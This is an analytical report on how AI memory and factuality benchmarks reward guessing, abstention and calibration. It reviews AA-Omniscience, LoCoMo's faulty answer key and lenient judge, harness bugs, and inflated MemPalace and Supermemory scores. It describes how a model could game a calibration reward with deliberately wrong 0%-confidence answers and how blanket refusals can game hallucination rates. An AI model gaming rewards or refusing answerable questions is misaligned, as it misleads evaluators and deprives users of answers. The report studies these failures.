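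| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. The copy trained only on correctness seems to have reported nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. A model that always reported 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37. The copy's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

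Training on correctness alone lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model was right more often. On the six other tests, accuracy barely changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. A second experiment, on mathematics problems, followed the same pattern. Correctness-only training raised calibration error on other subjects from 0.45 to 0.49, while training with the added term lowered it to 0.25.

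One weakness of the design is that the correctness-only copy was never trained to state its confidence but was tested on it. Damani and colleagues checked whether instructions could make up for this. Telling that copy to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The copy trained with the Brier term still had an error of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with the new reward.

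Rewarding only correctness gave the model no reason to be calibrated. The experiments suggest that a model can be honest about its uncertainty without losing much accuracy, though they used one fairly small model, and even the better copy remained overconfident on unfamiliar subjects.

### Reasoning training and abstention

A calibrated model can still answer a question it should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise and some have no known answer. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much medicine to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers also made new unanswerable questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems.

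The evaluation covered 20 models, and a language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. The judge's labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Larger Llama models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Abstention on unanswerable questions dropped by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, which the training was meant to improve. One of the reasoning models, s1.1, was more accurate than its ordinary version on answerable problems, so its training had succeeded by the usual measure.

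The reasoning models often invented the missing information. In many cases they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, the models can at least partly detect that a fact is missing, but training has not taught them how to act on it.

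Two further tests suggest that the reward for correct answers makes abstention worse. Tülu 3 is a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Training on example replies and then on human preferences generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing background. Abstention got worse in the next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. The earlier improvement also means that the poorer calibration in the GPT-4 plots is not evidence that preference training always makes a model guess more.

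In the other test, Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning raised accuracy, but it did not improve abstention on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it on another.

The pattern is not universal, since the same kind of test gave mixed results for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more SimpleQA questions unanswered than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggests that they may use the extra reasoning to recognise what they do not know. Reasoning can therefore help a model abstain, and the harm that Kirichenko and colleagues found probably depends on what developers reward during training.

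### Frontier models when mistakes cost points

All these experiments used models that are now old. For current ones, the best evidence is AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The score is

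100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

so a wrong answer cancels a right one and an abstention counts as zero. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. A high rate means that the model usually answers when it should abstain. It does not mean that most of its answers are false.

In the following table, the top two rows use figures from Jackson and colleagues. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The Fable 5.1 row is from an earlier state of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and the Fable 5.2 row is from the current one, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Entries marked ≈ are calculated from the others.

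| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | ≈40% | 88% | ≈14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | ≈33% | 58% | ≈10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | ≈24% | ≈73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% | 67 |

When Artificial Analysis launched its leaderboard in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score of 36 models, and only three scored above zero. GPT-5 was more accurate but lost far more points for mistakes. GPT-5.5 later had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, at 57%, but ranked third with a score of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first with 33.

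By late 2026 the leading score had risen to 67. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October, but models scored about 2 points lower on average on the new version, 1.1, so the change cannot explain the increase. Most of the progress has come from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than the leaders of 2025 did, but it still answers more than half of the questions it does not get right wrongly, rather than declining to answer.

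The hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest rate on the current leaderboard. A frontier model can therefore learn to decline nearly every question it would get wrong. It is unknown whether tests that penalise mistakes prompted Google to train for this.

### Whether the leaderboards have changed

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main leaderboards to change, so a separate test such as AA-Omniscience does not meet their demand by itself. Artificial Analysis has partly met it by including AA-Omniscience in the Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of models.

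Version 5 of the index, from October 2026, combines nine evaluations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience has 15% of the weight, with 10% for plain accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Four other evaluations, which together have 45% of the weight, give credit only for a correct answer or a passed set of tests. One of these is a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues had listed the exam among the benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", and the revised version still gives none.

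The Decision Index, a more specialised ranking, does use multiple-choice questions from that exam "with an option to decline", as Artificial Analysis puts it. Abstention therefore plays a small part in one prominent set of rankings, but a developer who wants to climb the main index still has much more to gain from right answers than from well-judged refusals.

### Needless refusals

Penalties for mistakes can make a model refuse to answer too often. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score zero on AA-Omniscience, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch. They reply that no real model behaved like this. The lowest attempt rate was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. The leading scores are also now far above zero.

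The hallucination rate is easier to game when it is reported alone. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Such a model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost every question.

Using this rate in the Intelligence Index can also lower a model's score when it learns to answer more questions correctly. Suppose that Fable 5.2 learned to answer another 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines. Its wrong answers would stay at 12%, but the share it did not get right would shrink from 21% to 20%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The accuracy component would add 0.10 points to its index score, but the hallucination component would subtract 0.14, leaving the score slightly lower. The AA-Omniscience score itself would rise from 67 to 68.

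At least some models could abstain more than they do by default without refusing answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing when a model should not answer. They found that it increased abstention on unanswerable questions in both ordinary and reasoning models, without significantly raising the share of abstentions that were mistaken. They doubt, however, that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness.

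### Gaming the confidence figure

If a test rewards accurate confidence, a model can learn to earn that reward without being useful. The simplest way is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report 0% confidence in it, so that the confidence is perfectly accurate. Damani and colleagues warn that training on calibration alone could teach a model to do this.

Their combined reward rules it out. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports exactly that, the expected reward is

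p − p(1 − p) = p²

A deliberately wrong answer has p = 0 and scores zero, so any answer with some chance of being right scores higher on average. The best strategy is to give the most likely answer and report its true probability.

A logarithmic penalty, also standard in forecasting, has no upper limit for confident mistakes. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would score about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a deliberate error at 0% confidence would score higher, at 0.

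*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a paper arguing for psychological methods of testing AI, points out that a model can learn phrases such as "I may be wrong" and remain poorly calibrated. The only way to detect this is to compare the model's expressions of doubt with its actual results. Even then, a model that reported 63% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated on average if 63% of its answers were right. Its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check, so a test also has to measure whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

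### When a guess is what the user wants

Sometimes a guess is more useful than an abstention. Someone trying to remember the name of a restaurant may recognise it when they see it, so a wrong suggestion does little harm. But if they ask for the date of a medical appointment, they may have no way to tell that the answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues handle both cases with the confidence target. With a target of zero, the evaluator can ask for the model's best guess.

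The choice of model can also depend on how much harm a mistake does. Claude Opus 5.5 led AA-Omniscience with a score of 48 when version 1.1 came out, so Gemini 4 Argon scored no higher than that. Given Argon's hallucination rate of 4%, it would give at most about 50 right answers and about 2 wrong ones on 100 questions, against 79 right and 12 wrong for Fable 5.2. Fable is the better choice if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon could be better only if a mistake did about three times that much harm.

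## LoCoMo's faulty answer key and lenient judge

Right-or-wrong marking works only if the answer key is accurate and the judge applies it correctly. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports faults in both. Penfield Labs develops its own memory product, so it stands to gain if buyers lose trust in a benchmark on which its rivals advertise high scores. But it published its list of errors and its scripts, so others can check the work.

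### Ninety-nine errors in the key

Penfield Labs checked the key for the 1,540 answerable questions and found 99 errors (6.4%) that would affect a score. A system that answered every question correctly would score 1,441 out of 1,540, or about 93.6%, if the judge followed the key strictly. A system can score higher only by repeating some of the key's mistakes or having a lenient judge, yet Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) lists claimed scores as high as 96.1%.

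In one error, the key identifies a car in a photo as a "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty", and the photo's caption reads "a red sports car". The name appears in a separate field of stock photo search terms, which memory systems never receive. A system that relied only on what it received would answer that the car was a red sports car of unknown make, and would lose the point.

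The key also gets a date wrong. On Thursday 25 May 2023, Melanie tells Caroline that she ran a charity race "last Saturday", which was 20 May. The key says "The Sunday before 25 May 2023", which was 21 May. In *Locomo-Plus*, a benchmark that extends LoCoMo, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that two human annotators marked a model's correct answer of Saturday wrong because they relied on the key. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answer against Melanie's message, marked it right and pointed out the inconsistency. Human marking therefore doesn't protect against a bad key unless the markers also read the conversation.

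In 24 questions, the answer key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. Suppose Melanie had adopted a puppy, but a question asked what pet Caroline had adopted, with "a puppy" as the reference answer. The judge would give the point to a system that mixed up the two speakers, and would mark a system wrong if it kept track of who said what and replied that it had no record of Caroline adopting a pet.

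Penfield Labs argues that so many errors make small differences between scores uninterpretable. This is somewhat too strong, because the errors affect every system, and two accurate systems will lose roughly the same points. The errors matter most near the maximum score. Mem0 reports 92.5% for its own product, or about 1,424 questions correct. If the answer key was right on all of those, only 17 correctly keyed questions would be left to gain, compared with 99 that have a faulty key. A developer tuning for a higher score would then have more to gain from matching the key's mistakes than from improving the system's memory.

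### How well the count holds up

Nobody appears to have published a review of each of the 99 errors. The best independent check is in *LazyMem*, a 2026 paper by Yu, Zhao and colleagues at East China Normal University, who tested their own memory system on the 314 answerable questions from the last two LoCoMo conversations. Three annotators found wrong reference answers to 19 of these questions (6.1%). The errors were similar to those in the audit and included wrong subjects, incorrect dates and unsupported claims about time. The error rate is also very close to the audit's, though the two groups may not have flagged exactly the same questions.

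Yu and colleagues' results raise a small doubt about the Ferrari. In one of their examples, the answer requires both a mansion and a Ferrari, and their system recalled the Ferrari. If it is the same car, the make may appear elsewhere in the conversation, and only "488 GTB" would be missing.

Two vendors report similar problems. Zep lists wrongly attributed statements and questions about details missing from the image captions. It also describes a question about when someone went camping, which is ambiguous because they camped in both July and August. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), who work at the memory company xmemory, cite the 6.4% estimate in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* and write that they had already found many of the errors themselves, but they give no count.

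Petrov and colleagues also object to questions whose answers nobody stated. One asks what John's financial status might be, and the reference answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". The only evidence listed is John's message that his kids "have so much and others don't". The answer is a reasonable inference, so this is not an error like the wrong Sunday. But the question tests a model's reasoning as much as its memory, and a system that asserted only what the record supports would lose the point.

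### The judge and vague answers

Penfield Labs next tested the judge. It wrote a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, mark them with the settings and prompts used in published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of vague answers, which identified the topic but gave no details. These rates are consistent only if almost all of the 1,540 answers were vague, so the 62.81% mainly measures how often the judge accepts vague answers, not wrong answers in general.

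For the question about when Caroline went to the support group, "14 May 2023" would be a specific wrong answer. A vague answer might be "Caroline went to the group around the time she was catching up with Melanie, and it meant a lot to her." Weak memory systems often give vague answers like this because they find the right conversation but can't extract the fact.

Penfield Labs attributes the judge to LoCoMo, but LoCoMo originally used F1 scoring, under which the vague reply would score close to zero. Scoring became tolerant of vague answers when other researchers and vendors replaced F1 with a judge.

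It is also debatable whether a vague answer is wrong. If someone had grilled salmon for dinner and the system says "seafood", it has remembered something. Li and colleagues use this example to justify a "partial" mark, between correct and wrong, for factual questions. They mark questions about time only right or wrong, because a nearly right date is still wrong. A harness with only two marks must give "seafood" full credit or none, and GPT-4o mini often gave full credit to answers that contained even less information.

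### What tuning against this judge rewards

Suppose that a system has found the right conversation but is unsure of the detail, and that its best specific answer has probability p of being right. It can give that answer, reply vaguely or abstain. If the judge accepts every correct answer and treats wrong ones as it did in the audit, the average scores are

specific answer: p + 0.11(1 − p)

vague answer: 0.63

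abstention: 0

The vague answer scores higher than the specific one whenever p is below about 58%. It also scores higher than abstaining in most published runs, because they leave out the unanswerable questions.

A developer can favour vague answers without intending to. Suppose the system is unsure about 300 of the 1,540 questions, and its specific answers to them would be right 40% of the time. Abstaining on all 300 would earn nothing. Specific answers would earn about 140 points, including 20 for wrong answers that the judge accepted. The developer then changes the answer prompt so that the model describes what it found in general terms when it is unsure. The judge now accepts about 188 of the 300 replies, and the total score rises by about 3 percentage points. A developer who compares prompts by score will keep the new one, even though the memory hasn't changed and users get fewer of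 the names and dates they asked for.

The same judge also weakens the incentive to improve the memory. If vague answers score 0.63 points on average, getting the exact date right adds only 0.37. A developer would gain more by improving how often the system finds the right topic than by making it record details accurately.

There is no evidence that any vendor has deliberately exploited this incentive. Mem0's published LoCoMo prompt works against it by instructing the model to give a specific answer in fewer than five or six words. That length also suits F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Li and colleagues found that word-overlap scores peaked when replies were about as long as the reference answers, which average 5.18 tokens.

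### Whether a stronger judge changes the result

The audit's result applies directly only to GPT-4o mini with those prompts. Some evaluations use other judges; Memori Labs, for example, judged its LoCoMo results with GPT-4.1-mini.

Yu and colleagues used a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the judge and found the opposite bias. They compared 12 methods on their 314 LoCoMo questions, and three annotators checked all 3,768 marks. The judge had rejected 293 correct answers and accepted one incorrect answer. The corrected scores imply that the methods gave nearly 1,300 wrong answers in total, so the judge accepted fewer than one in a thousand of them.

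Some of its rejections were pedantic, such as refusing "3" when the key had "3 weddings", or the reverse. It also failed to recognise that phrases such as "last week" referred to the right date. In other cases, the system gave the correct answer but added a caution such as "no exact date is given", and the judge ignored the answer. A harsh judge can therefore also discourage honesty, by marking down answers that mention uncertainty.

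These mistakes changed which system appeared better. NanoMemory, a memory system that condenses what it retrieves, scored 0.68, while a plain search that returned the 50 most relevant messages scored 0.66. The judge had wrongly rejected 13 answers from NanoMemory and 25 from the plain search. After correction, the plain search led 0.74 to 0.72.

The two tests don't contradict each other, because they used different answers as well as different judges. Penfield Labs wrote its answers to fool the judge, whereas Yu and colleagues collected ordinary replies from systems told to be concise and to state what was missing, so they probably received few vague ones. In *Locomo-Plus*, the LoCoMo scores of six models changed by only 0.7 to 3.3 points when Li and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4o as the judge, but they too tested ordinary replies rather than answers written to fool a judge.

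Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would give the audit's vague answers to a stronger judge. A newer judge would probably be stricter, but how much stricter it would be with vague answers is unknown.

### Replies and corrections

Users of LoCoMo had reported faults in its data before the audit. In 2025 a GitHub user, hironow, told Mem0's developers about seven faulty evidence references in the file, some pointing to lines that do not exist, and offered corrections. The developers replied that they had used the public dataset unmodified and that their results were unaffected because they had relied only on the reference answers. That defence is fair for end-to-end accuracy, though such faults could distort retrieval recall, which depends on the evidence references. It does not cover the 99 errors, which are in the answers themselves.

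Mem0's 2026 leaderboard article lists two limitations of LoCoMo: its conversations are short by current standards, and it doesn't explicitly test updated facts. The article doesn't mention the errors in the answer key. It attributes disagreements among published scores to differences in judges, answering models and the processing of search results.

LoCoMo's creators appear not to have replied to the audit or released a corrected key. Yu and colleagues were still finding wrong reference answers in summer 2026. According to Penfield Labs, *Locomo-Plus* inherited all 1,540 questions unchanged, so it relied on the faulty key even though its team had noticed the wrong Sunday.

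### Two faults in developers' own harnesses

Bugs in the code that runs a benchmark can make its scores misleading even if the answer key is perfect. Two developers of memory systems have described finding such bugs in their own work.

AutoMem's *We Found Bugs in Our Own Benchmarks (The Real Numbers Are Better)* explains why its earlier LoCoMo score of 90.53% was wrong. The test code checked whether the system's reply contained the reference answer. LoCoMo's unanswerable questions have no ordinary reference answer, so the code searched for an empty string, which every text contains. The system therefore scored 100% on these questions whatever it replied.

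The same missing field can cause the opposite fault. *ATANT v1.1* quotes a matching function from Mem0's code that returns "false" whenever the reference answer is empty, so even a correct refusal is marked wrong. The same replies to the 446 questions would get nearly full marks from one harness and almost none from the other.

AutoMem had a second bug that lowered its score. For questions about time, the harness looked for dates in the question instead of the answer. Fixing this raised the temporal score from 22.2% to 92.06% on a small test set. The two faults partly cancelled out, which helped the total look plausible. The developer found them after building tools that showed the results by category.

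The corrected post still makes a doubtful comparison. It claims that AutoMem beats a rival, CORE, by about one point, 89.27% to 88.24%, but AutoMem's score comes from only 233 questions in two conversations. On all ten conversations, AutoMem's figures work out to 1,312 of the 1,540 answerable questions answered correctly, or 85.2%, three points below CORE.

The second case concerns Weft, a memory system built for coding sessions. Its developer tested it on the easier oracle version of LongMemEval, and mediumroast's *My Memory System Cheated To Beat LongMemEval Until I Fixed It* reports an initial score of 69.0%. Weft was supposed to extract short facts from each session. A language model classified the text first, but it wrapped its output in formatting that Weft's parser could not read. When the parser failed, Weft stored the whole session as a single memory.

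| | With the parser fault | After the fix | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 questions | 69.0% | 43.6% | 89.2% |
| What the assistant said | 87.5% | 16.1% | 98.2% |
| Several sessions | 60.2% | 45.9% | 87.2% |
| Preferences | 66.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |

With the fault fixed, Weft extracted facts as intended and lost most of what the questions asked about. The developer then redesigned it to store every message separately, with its speaker and date. The new design also scored 83.7% on about half of the questions in the harder S version.

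mediumroast calls the first score a lie and accuses the system of destroying the test data. The fault actually did the reverse, since it preserved the conversations that the working extractor would have thrown away. The 69.0% was a real result for a system that stored whole sessions, but the developer believed it was a result for one that extracted facts. Someone who cared only about the score would have undone the fix when it fell by 25 points, and would never have learned that the extraction was failing.

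Reports by a single developer are good evidence that such faults occur and can go unnoticed, especially when the developer admits that a published score was too high. They are weaker evidence for the corrected scores, which come from the same person and the same harness. Weft's code was still private when its developer wrote the post, so nobody else could check the 89.2% score. The two cases also can't establish how common these faults are. Both posts end with a score the developer was happy to advertise, and developers who find a fault without a better score to report have less reason to publish.

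## Two headline scores of spring 2026, MemPalace and Supermemory

In spring 2026, two developers of memory systems announced perfect or nearly perfect benchmark scores about two weeks apart. Supermemory, a company that sells a hosted memory service, reported about 99% on LongMemEval in March and then called its announcement a parody. MemPalace, a free open-source system, launched in April with claims of 100% on both LongMemEval and LoCoMo. Both developers had published enough detail for a careful reader to work out how the scores were produced.

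### The MemPalace launch

Ben Sigman, who runs a Bitcoin lending platform, announced MemPalace on X on 6 April as a joint project with the actress Milla Jovovich. According to HackerNoon's *Resident Evil Star Milla Jovovich Shipped an AI Memory System*, he claimed that it had "a perfect score on the standard benchmark", beat every free or paid product, and needed no API key (a paid account with a model provider). Penfield, who has a competing product, reports in *Milla Jovovich just released an AI memory system* that the post had more than 1.5 million views within a day.

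MemPalace sorts stored text into "wings", "rooms" and "drawers", after the technique of remembering things by placing them in an imagined building. According to MemPalace's *MemPal Benchmark Results* (2026), its basic benchmark run used a simpler method, storing each session word for word as one document. The system then compared the question with every session using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. For 483 of the 500 questions (96.6%) in LongMemEval's S version, the five closest sessions included at least one marked as evidence.

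This basic result has held up best. Dey and Viradecha (2026) report in *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* that anyone can reproduce it by storing verbatim text in ChromaDB, the open-source database that MemPalace uses, with the default settings. In the database, wings and rooms are only labels that a search can filter by. When MemPalace used rooms to guide the search, recall fell to 89.4%. The 96.6% is therefore evidence for storing conversations whole, as are Wu and colleagues' experiments, but not for the palace structure the product is named after.

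### 100% on LoCoMo

In the LoCoMo run, the search returned up to 50 sessions per question. The ten conversations have between 19 and 32 sessions each, so the search always returned the whole conversation and could not miss a relevant session. Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then ranked the sessions by relevance.

The developers' notes describe the result as both "structurally guaranteed" and a test of Sonnet's reading comprehension, which are different things. If the harness gave credit for a session anywhere among the 50, the score would have been 100% even if Sonnet had ordered them at random. If it gave credit only for sessions in Sonnet's first five or ten, the score measured how well Sonnet picks out a session from a whole conversation. Either way, MemPalace's search contributed nothing, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart.

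When it retrieved ten sessions per question, the basic search found the evidence for 60.3% of questions. For comparison, ten sessions are about 37% of an average LoCoMo conversation, so ten sessions chosen at random would include any given session more than a third of the time. Adding keyword rules raised recall to 88.9% without using a language model.

These runs included the unanswerable questions. With the keyword rules, recall was highest on these (95.3%), and leaving them out would lower overall recall to about 87%. But MemPalace got credit on them for finding the passage that the question misrepresents, not for recognising that the passage doesn't support an answer.

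Penfield argues that 100% on LoCoMo is impossible because the errors it found in the answer key put the ceiling at about 93.6%. That ceiling applies to end-to-end accuracy. MemPalace's harness compared session labels and did not use the reference answers, so errors in those answers could not have lowered its score.

### Seventeen questions on LongMemEval

MemPalace's developers found the other 17 LongMemEval questions in five steps.

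| Version | What changed | Recall@5 | Net questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | | 96.6% | |
| Hybrid v1 | Favours sessions that share words with the question | 97.8% | 6 |
| Hybrid v2 | Favours sessions near the date the question refers to | 98.4% | 3 |
| Hybrid v2 with Haiku | Claude Haiku, a small language model, reorders the results | 98.8% | 2 |
| Hybrid v3 with Haiku | Sixteen text patterns detect stated preferences | 99.4% | 3 |
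| Hybrid v4 with Haiku | Three rules for the three remaining failures | 100% | 3 |

In the last step, the developers wrote a rule for each of the three questions that every earlier version had failed. One question contained a phrase in quotation marks, so the search now favours sessions that contain the quoted phrase. Another mentioned someone called Rachel, so the search also favours sessions that contain a name from the question.

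The third question was about a high school reunion, and in the relevant session, the user recalled the debate team. The developers added patterns such as "I still remember" and "when I was in high school". When a session matches one, the system writes an extra searchable note, in this case that the user has good memories of high school. The three missing sessions rose to first, second and third place.

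The developers called this "teaching to the test" in their notes. They added that they could not tell whether the rules would help or hurt performance on other questions, because they had measured on the same questions they had tuned on.

Such rules have some use, since people do search for names and quoted phrases, but how well they work can depend on the benchmark. On LoCoMo, both speakers' names appear in every session, so treating names as keywords did not help distinguish one session from another, and the developers had to remove them from the keyword scoring.

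In the notes, the developers defend the earlier steps as honest because each addressed a category of failures rather than single questions. But those steps differ only in degree from fixing single questions. The developers wrote the 16 preference patterns after reviewing the wrong answers by hand, and each pattern corresponds to a failure they found. LongMemEval has only 30 preference questions. Of these scores, only the 96.6% involved no tuning on the test.

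Other vendors tune in the same way, including Nunchi AI, which sells a memory engine and criticised benchmark gaming in an article on its own LongMemEval score of 83.2%. Its developers studied 46 wrong answers and found that in 20 of them the model had stopped counting too early. They told it to list every item before counting and ran the same 500 questions again, which gained them the last 2.6 points. The instruction may well help users too, but a score on the same questions is a poor measure of how much. Nunchi AI did publish its failed versions, one of which scored 60.8%, so readers can see that the final score was the best of several attempts.

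### The 450 "held-out" questions

MemPalace's developers then split the 500 questions at random into 50 for tuning and 450 held out. Version 4, run without a language model, scored 98.4% on the 450. The developers say on GitHub that they tuned this version on the 50, and they call the 98.4% score "the honest generalisable figure".

Held-out questions are useful only if nobody has looked at them during tuning. Critics objected that MemPalace's developers split the questions after making the fixes, and the project's own files support this objection. The notes describe the split as the remedy for having tuned on the test. The runs that scored 100% are dated 25 March, and the run on the 450 held-out questions is dated ten minutes after midnight that night. By then the developers had run earlier versions on all 500 questions and studied the failures.

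The three questions behind the last fixes also came from the full 500. A random split would put all three among the 450 about 73% of the time, and at least one 99.9% of the time. Yet according to the notes, nobody had seen the 450 during development.

Three questions out of 450 could have inflated the score by at most 0.7 points. The earlier tuning probably had a larger effect, since the keyword and date rules had gained nine questions on the full set. The notes also give the result as 442 out of 450, which is 98.2% rather than 98.4%.

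A bigger problem is the developers' conclusion that the fixes are "real, not overfit". Version 2, which had none of the three fixes, had already scored 98.4% on all 500 questions without a language model. Version 4 did no better on nine-tenths of the same questions, so the result is no evidence that the fixes help with any questions other than the three they were written for.

The developers instead compared the 98.4% with the 100% and found the small gap reassuring. But Haiku had reordered the results only in the 100% run, so the gap reflects two changes. A fair test would run version 4 with and without the three rules on questions written after the rules were final.

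### Recall presented as accuracy

Every MemPalace score so far is retrieval recall. Sigman's post used the word "recall", and MemPalace's release notes labelled the score "R@5". But the same notes called MemPalace "the highest-scoring AI memory system ever benchmarked", and the project's comparison table ranked its recall against rivals' end-to-end accuracy, such as the 94.87% that Mastra reported.

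The rule for a hit was also lenient. Penfield points out that one marked session in the top five was enough, even for questions that need several. The harness also computed a strict score that required every marked session, but the developers advertised the lenient one.

The lenient rule makes some hard questions look easy. The basic version scored 98.5% on questions that combine several sessions, against 93% to 96% on the three types that need only one. Questions that combine sessions are harder for a system that has to answer them, but under this rule they give the search more sessions that would earn the point. On the abstention questions, MemPalace also got its point for finding a marked session rather than for declining to answer.

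Dey and Viradecha put MemPalace's end-to-end accuracy on LongMemEval at about 67.2%, nearly 30 points below its recall. Their table does not list the model that wrote the answers, which can greatly affect the score. With retrieval and prompts held fixed, Nunchi AI scored 83.2% using GPT-4o to write the answers and 63.8% using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The gap between MemPalace's recall and its accuracy is probably large, but its size is uncertain.

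Recall and accuracy are easy to confuse. Dey and Viradecha note that MemPalace withdrew its comparison tables for mixing the two, but their own comparison, which they say uses recall throughout, lists Mastra's accuracy score of 94.9% under the heading R@5.

### What MemPalace corrected

The notes about teaching to the test were already public at launch, since Penfield quoted them the next day, but Sigman's post left them out. The post also combined scores and features from different versions. Both 100% runs needed paid calls to Claude, while the basic version, which needs no API key, had scored 96.6% on LongMemEval and 60.3% on LoCoMo. The post also claimed to have more than doubled Mem0's score on ConvoMem, a third benchmark. That claim again compared recall with accuracy, and the test covered only 250 of ConvoMem's more than 75,000 questions.

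Jovovich and Sigman published a first correction on 7 April, which MemPalace's *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026) reproduces. They withdrew or qualified several claims about features, including a 34% gain from the palace structure, but maintained that the 100% score on LongMemEval was real because they had the result files.

A week later the project also removed both 100% scores from its public comparisons, along with the tables that compared its recall with rivals' accuracy. Two figures in those tables, for Mem0 and Zep, had no published source. The project thanked dial481, the GitHub account that hosts Penfield's audit of LoCoMo. Much of the correction therefore came from a competitor's work.

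The project's GitHub page now leads with the 96.6% score. MemPalace explains there that it does not advertise 100% because it gained the last 0.6 points by inspecting specific wrong answers, and that it leaves out rivals because they publish different measures. But the page still describes the 98.4% score as tuned on only 50 questions. The correction record also dates the phrase "teaching to the test" to February, although the notes are headed March 2026 and the 100% runs took place on 25 March.

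### Supermemory's eight answers

According to lin-guanguo's *Supermemory Technical Research Report* (2026), Supermemory published *We broke the frontier in agent memory* on 22 March. It announced a score of about 99% on LongMemEval's S version for an experimental system separate from the company's product.

In that system, three language-model agents read the sessions and extract six kinds of facts, such as preferences, events and updates. When a question arrives, three more agents search these facts and collect excerpts from the original sessions. Several copies of an answering model then receive this material, each with a different specialised prompt, such as one for counting or one for dates.

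In the run that scored 98.6%, eight such variants each wrote an answer. A question counted as correct if any of the eight was right, as secondary accounts report and Supermemory's own post confirms. lin-guanguo calls this an oracle score, because a user who doesn't already know the answer couldn't tell which of the eight is right.

Under this rule, a system also doesn't have to choose between guessing and abstaining. One refusal among the eight replies is enough to get credit for an unanswerable question, and one lucky guess is enough for an answerable one, even if the other seven replies are refusals.

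Each extra answer also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge accepts 3% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of eight wrong answers about 22% of the time.

### What any-of-eight marking can add

If each try has probability p of being right and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

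With p = 0.45, the score is 70% with two tries, 91% with four, and 1 − 0.55⁸, or 99.2%, with eight. A company could therefore advertise 99% for a system that is wrong more often than it is right. A company benefits in a similar way when it enters many versions of a chatbot in a public ranking and publishes only the best, though it has to pick one version for all questions.

Real variants gain less because their errors are correlated. Supermemory's eight variants all read the same retrieved material, so they will probably all fail if a needed fact is missing from it and all succeed if the fact is stated plainly.

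Suppose that each variant has an 80% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. The average is still 45%. Eight tries solve almost all of the first half but only 57% of the second (1 − 0.9⁸), for a total of 78%. If the variants were always right or wrong together, eight tries would score 45%, the same as one.

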